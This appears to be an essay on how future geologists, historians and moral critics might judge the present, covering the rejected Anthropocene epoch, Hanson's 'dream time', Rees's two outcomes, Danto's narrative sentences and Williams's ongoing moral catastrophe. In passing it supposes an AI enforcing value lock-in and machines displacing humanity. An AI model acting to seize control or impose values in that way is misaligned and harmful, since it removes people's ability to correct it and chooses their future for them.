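Some geologists think the present already deserves a place on the geological timescale. The chemist Paul Crutzen popularised the name "Anthropocene" in 2000, and in 2023 a working group formally proposed it as a new epoch. It would have followed the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago when the last ice age ended. The proposal used a layer of mud from Crawford Lake in Canada as its reference and 1952 as its starting date, when the first thermonuclear explosion spread plutonium around the world.

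In March 2024 the responsible subcommission rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4, with a few abstentions. Approval needed 60 per cent, according to IBB-CSIC (2024), a botanical institute in Barcelona. Two weeks later the International Union of Geological Sciences confirmed the decision and said that the word would remain "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system" (IUGS, 2024).

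The main objection was to the date. The geographer Erle Ellis, quoted in Zalasiewicz and Head (2024), said that such a recent and shallow boundary left out deeper evidence of how people had changed the planet. Farmers had been clearing forests for thousands of years before 1952. Zalasiewicz and Head suspect that many geologists also found it hard to accept an epoch as short as one human lifetime. Zalasiewicz chaired the subcommission and Head was a vice-chair, and both refused to vote because they did not want to legitimise the process.

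Two years later, in Hindustan Times' *Anthropocene was rejected as geological epoch*, the proposal's supporters wrote that nobody had disputed their evidence from 12 sites around the world. Other researchers criticise how the decision was made. Georg Schäfer, quoted in Alto Adige's *Braccio di ferro sull'Antropocene, la bocciatura fu irregolare*, says that geologists may legitimately reject a proposal, but that nobody has published an adequate scientific justification for rejecting this one.

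*The Anthropocene as an event, not an epoch* (2022) had already offered an alternative. An epoch must begin everywhere at once, but farming and industry reached different places at different times. Geologists call changes spread out in this way "events". *The proposed Anthropocene Epoch/Series is underpinned by an extensive array* (Head, Zalasiewicz and colleagues, 2022) replied that the mid-twentieth-century signals are numerous enough to mark a boundary.

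The Anthropocene would be just as important if it were called an event. In *The Anthropocene Event*, Ellis compares it with the Great Oxidation Event, which changed the planet more than the start of most epochs did. The vote was about how to divide the geological timescale, so it has little bearing on how much people have changed the Earth. In *The meaning of the Anthropocene*, Zalasiewicz, Thomas and colleagues (2024) argue that the idea of a planetary transition in the mid-twentieth century remains useful without official status.

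### A brief aberration or a new eon

Geologists normally draw boundaries around events that finished long ago and whose effects are clear. Spiridonov (2025), in *How Will the Anthropocene Be Remembered?*, points out that the Anthropocene is unfinished, so nobody can yet say how large it will be. New plastics and alloys appear in the mud only while people make them. If humans soon died out or became much less numerous, the air, seas and ecosystems would start to recover immediately and would settle into a state fairly similar to the one before our species. A future geologist would see many chemical measurements spike sharply and then return to normal, which would look like a short-lived aberration.

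The geologist could also easily miss the spike. Geologists studying long periods usually take samples hundreds of thousands of years apart or more. They look more closely where the fossils change, which is how they discovered evidence of the asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs. At Stevns Klint in Denmark, a few centimetres of clay separate two thick beds of chalk. The fossils above and below are so different that researchers tested the clay and found iridium, a metal that is rare on Earth but common in asteroids.

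Spiridonov thinks fossils will be our most lasting mark. Large animals began to disappear about 50,000 years ago as people spread beyond Africa. People later took rats, cats and farm animals to continents and islands the animals could not have reached alone. Some of these animals' descendants will evolve into new species. Tens of thousands of years usually leave less than a metre of rock on the seabed, so the last mammoths and the first plastics would seem almost simultaneous. Spiridonov expects a future geologist to put the boundary near the start of the Holocene or earlier, rather than in 1952.

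The word "aberration" fits the chemical record better than the fossil record, because the climate could return to its earlier state, while extinctions such as the mammoth's are permanent. It is uncertain how much the fossil record will change. Spiridonov thinks the damage so far is much smaller than in the five great mass extinctions. If a true mass extinction follows, recovery could take up to 40 million years, more than a hundred times as long as our species has existed.

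The astrobiologist David Grinspoon thinks that even an epoch may be too small a unit for the present. Earth has had four eons, the longest divisions of geological time. In *Earth in Human Hands*, Grinspoon writes that the last three began with the origin of life, the rise of oxygen and the spread of animals and plants. He suggests that a fifth may be starting, in which thinking becomes part of how the planet works. In Scientific American's *Can Humans Outsmart Extinction?*, he calls it the "Sapiezoic", from the Latin for wise.

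Grinspoon imagines observers on another planet. They could have noticed oxygen destabilising the Earth's atmosphere and, much later, forest fires glowing on its night side. Now they would see lit cities and spacecraft leaving to orbit other worlds. But these would not make an eon unless people, or whatever follows them, went on managing the planet for hundreds of millions of years, by deflecting asteroids, preventing ice ages and eventually shading the Earth from a brighter Sun. Two hundred million years would be more than 600 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

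Grinspoon and Spiridonov both think the outcome depends on whether people survive, so they could both be right. The present would be an aberration if people simply disappeared, but a new eon, the Sapiezoic, would require abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Grinspoon says that humans have global influence without global control. A successful Sapiezoic might also be hard to see in the rocks, since part of the evidence would be the absence of ice ages that would otherwise have happened.

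### Hanson's "dream time"

Our distant descendants might compare us with themselves and with our ancestors. In his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, Robin Hanson argues that those descendants would resemble our ancestors more than either group resembles us.

His argument begins with growth, which he expects to slow greatly because, as in Karnofsky's calculation, a galaxy has too few atoms to support it for long. He expects discovery to slow too, because people will already have found most of what is worth knowing.

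Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Birth rates have fallen in rich countries, but some groups, such as the Hutterites, have had much larger families than their neighbours. Suppose such a group makes up a thousandth of the population and doubles every 25 years, while the rest of the population stays the same size. In 250 years the group will be as large as everyone else combined. If groups like this eventually outgrow the economy, income per person will fall until most people have barely enough to live on. Hanson thinks people could still be basically happy in such a world.

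Today almost anyone can talk to almost anyone else, so fashions and ideas spread around the world. If our descendants settle distant galaxies, a message and its reply might take a billion years. Tastes in music change in ten years, so a single culture could not hold together across such distances.

| | Foragers | Rich countries today | Distant descendants, according to Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Almost too slow to notice | Doubling within a lifetime | Almost too slow to notice |
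| Income | Near subsistence | Far above it | Near subsistence |
| Contact between distant cultures | Rare | Constant | Rare |
| Behaviour | Mostly adaptive | Often unadaptive | Adaptive |

Behaviour is "adaptive" here if it helps people leave descendants. Hanson thinks our ancestors had many false beliefs that did them little harm, because those beliefs had evolved along with their way of life. People who liked sweet food, for example, ate more fruit. Our surroundings have changed too quickly for instincts like this to keep up, and we are rich enough to survive our mistakes. We eat sweets, watch advertisements, and spend money on medicine that doesn't make us healthier. Hanson finds it most striking that we have far fewer children than we could afford.

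Hanson calls this period the "dream time" because delusions can now affect the course of history. Our connected world has to make a few choices together, for example about nuclear weapons or dangerous robots, and a mistaken belief could permanently change what our descendants are able to do. He expects them to set their grandest stories in our time.

The claim about growth is the strongest part of this argument, since physical limits make it very hard to avoid. The claim about poverty is much weaker. One reader of the essay objected that societies are unlikely to let people have as many children as they like once this causes serious problems. Hanson answers that limits would have to apply almost everywhere, because otherwise the people best at evading them would become more common. But an AI or government that achieved value lock-in could enforce such limits. Children also leave the groups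 they were born into, and Hutterite families have become much smaller since the 1950s.

Hanson's use of "delusion" is also open to question, because he applies it both to false beliefs and to values that don't favour having descendants. Someone who believes that sugar cures infections has made a mistake, but a couple who prefer to have two children when they know they could raise six have not, though natural selection may favour people who choose differently.

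In 2024 Hanson concluded that he had narrowly missed a more important point. He now puts more weight on *cultural drift*, in which customs change without much to keep them adaptive. When there were thousands of separate cultures, those with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear and be replaced by others. Today there are fewer distinct cultures, customs change faster within each one, and wealth and peace protect them from the results of their mistakes. Hanson says that in 2009 he had not considered how this could make matters worse as the dream time went on, or how painful it might be to bring back the old pressures.

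This revision would make our time look more like the start of a decline than a strange holiday. Falling birth rates fit this view well. It is harder to tell which other new customs are harmful drift and which come from people learning something. The spread of democracy and the abolition of slavery were also rapid cultural changes, and success in wars against neighbours would be a poor measure of their value.

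### Rees's two outcomes

Martin Rees offers a choice between two verdicts in an article on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. He imagines aliens who have watched the Earth throughout its 4.5 billion years. For nearly all that time, they would have seen only gradual change as continents drifted and species evolved and died out. In the last few thousand years, they would have seen farmland spread and then, in an instant by their standards, carbon dioxide rise and the first rockets launch.

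In one of Rees's two outcomes, biological, digital or environmental disasters ruin humanity's prospects. The aliens would then see a species that gained power over its planet and failed to look after it. In the other, people survive these dangers and begin a post-human evolution, in which electronic beings spread far beyond the Earth. Our time would then matter mainly because of what it started. Lovelock hoped for something similar in his Novacene.

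There are other possibilities. People might stay on Earth for millions of years without changing much. The two outcomes could also happen together. If machines displaced humanity and then spread through the galaxy, they might celebrate our century as their origin, although it would have been a catastrophe for people.

Future judgments of the present are also subject to an observation selection effect, because people can make them only if humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an even chance of destroying itself this century. Everyone who later writes the century's history will live in a world where humanity survived, and they may conclude that we were careful when we were only lucky. We should allow for the same effect when we look back at the Cold War, because nobody would be studying it if it had ended in a war that killed everyone.

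### What people at the time can't know

Even a perfect record made at the time would lack descriptions that historians can give only later. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an "Ideal Chronicler" who knows everything that happens, including what everybody is thinking, and writes it down immediately. In 1618 the Chronicler could describe how Protestant nobles in Prague threw two governors out of a window. But the Chronicler could not write that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because that sentence also refers to the war's end in 1648.

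Danto called statements of this kind *narrative sentences*. They describe an event by its connection to something later, and much of what historians write depends on them. More detailed knowledge of 1618 would not have helped the Chronicler, because the later events had not happened yet. Similarly, the first cell with a mitochondrion became the start of a major transition only because of what its descendants did.

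An event's significance can also keep changing. A historian in 2100 might describe the 2020s as the beginning of an age of plenty, and one in 2300 as the beginning of a long decline. Both could describe every event of the decade accurately. The significance of the present can't be settled as long as history continues.

People can sometimes guess which events will prove important. Many realised in August 1945 that the atomic bomb would. In *Predicting history* (2019), Joseph Risi, Amit Sharma and colleagues tested how accurate such guesses usually are. They used almost two million declassified cables that American diplomats sent and received between 1973 and 1979. They estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time from information such as its urgency and secrecy, then checked which cables government historians had chosen decades later for the official record of American foreign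 policy.

The two judgements matched poorly. Many cables that had seemed important did not interest the historians, and many that the historians chose had attracted little attention. Computer models that also used the text of the cables could pick out some of the historic ones, but they still rated far too many cables as important and missed many that mattered. Both kinds of error increased as the models considered more documents.

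Part of the difficulty is that historic cables are rare. Suppose historians eventually choose 2,000 cables out of two million, or one in a thousand, and diplomats recognise 80 per cent of these while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the rest. The diplomats will correctly flag 1,600 cables and wrongly flag almost 20,000. Only about 7 per cent of the cables they flag will be historic, even though their judgement is quite good. MacAskill's doubts that the present is the hinge of history rest on the same arithmetic.

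The study is a limited guide to our own time. Diplomats mark a cable as urgent because someone must act on it quickly, not necessarily because they think historians will care about it. The historians worked for the same government and looked back only a few decades. A routine cable is also very different from a technology that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars. The result is a good reason to distrust claims that an ordinary week's news is historic, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI is important.

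Later historians can also misjudge an era, because they see what happened and not what would have happened otherwise. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. If they had done nothing, people in the late twenty-first century would have had good reason to call the 1980s a turning point. Because they acted, histories of the period may mention the agreement only briefly. The most useful thing anyone does this century could likewise be to prevent something that nobody later thinks about. Historians are therefore better at judging how large events were than how much influence the people who lived through them had.

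### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

A moral critic would ask how we treated each other and other creatures. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our society is probably doing something terribly wrong on a large scale without knowing it.

He argues partly from experience. Nearly every known past society committed great wrongs that most of its members thought acceptable, such as slavery, conquest or the subjection of women. These people were often intelligent and sincere. Most would have said that their own society was an exception, so our confidence that ours is one is weak evidence that it is.

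This argument doesn't require our moral standards to be correct. Past societies disagreed deeply with one another and with us about who counts morally and how they should be treated. If our standards are right, most earlier societies were badly wrong, and we would be surprisingly lucky to live in one of the first that wasn't. If our standards are mistaken, we are already making the kind of error Williams describes. To avoid both conclusions, someone would have to think that a society can be wrong only by its own standards.

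His other argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. We might be mistaken about which beings matter morally, what harms them, or how much we owe to strangers and to people not yet born. Each mistake may seem unlikely, but if there are ten independent possibilities, each with a 5 per cent chance of being a real catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With twenty possibilities it is about 64 per cent. The possibilities aren't fully independent, and the 5 per cent is only an example, so the total could be lower or higher.

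Caution alone is not enough, because avoiding one possible wrong can mean committing another. A ban on animal experiments would prevent a great deal of suffering if animals matter as much as some philosophers believe, but it might also delay treatments for dying people. Williams recommends putting much more effort into moral and factual research, and keeping enough wealth and flexibility to change course quickly once we discover a mistake.

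People who try to predict what their descendants will condemn often choose things they already dislike. For *How Will We Think about the Past in the Future?* (2025), the journal *Dædalus* asked writers and scholars to look back on our time. A legal scholar expects dismay at the technology police use, a tax lawyer expects shock at the tax system, and a theatre director expects horror at how we treat art as a product. They may all be right, but Williams is most concerned about wrongs that hardly anyone has noticed. The planetary scientist Lindy Elkins-Tanton imagines several futures, including some in which people see us as barbarians and others in which they see us as technological gods.

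### Wiser, or merely the winners

Later judges would have the advantage of knowing what our actions caused, and they might have discovered facts that change a moral question completely. If scientists learn how much fish suffer, for instance, people will be able to judge our treatment of fish better than we can now.

But people also tend to approve of whatever produced them. Spiridonov expects future geologists of another species to treat their own plants and animals as normal, and to see the disruption we caused as a necessary step towards their existence. Most people are similarly glad that the asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs fell, because mammals benefited.

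Hanson goes further and doubts that changes in values are mostly moral progress. He thinks new attitudes come largely from people adapting to new conditions. Farming societies needed obedience and hard work, so farmers came to value them, and rich people later returned to some of the freer habits of foragers. If he is right, our descendants will disapprove of us for much the same reasons we disapprove of medieval farmers, and those farmers would have disapproved of both us and our descendants.

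The risk is greatest after a value lock-in, because everyone who came later would share the same values and agree that locking them in had been right. Their agreement would not be evidence that it was right, because locking in terrible values would have produced just as much agreement.

One way to tell whether a later moral judgment reflects learning, rather than just one view winning out over another, is to ask whether it rests on reasons that people at the time could have recognised. The condemnation of slavery clearly does. Enslaved people knew they were being wronged, and some said so in terms their owners understood. A judge in the year 3000 would deserve to be taken seriously if they could point to evidence we ignored, or to a principle we accepted for ourselves but did not apply to others, but not if they could say only that nobody lives like us any more.

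The test is harder to apply when the victims can't object, as with animals or people not yet born. We might also fail to recognise a good reason when we hear one, as slave owners did despite hearing many. Later judges are likely to be right about what our actions caused, but they will be better judges of whether those actions were wrong only if people have remained free to disagree in the meantime.
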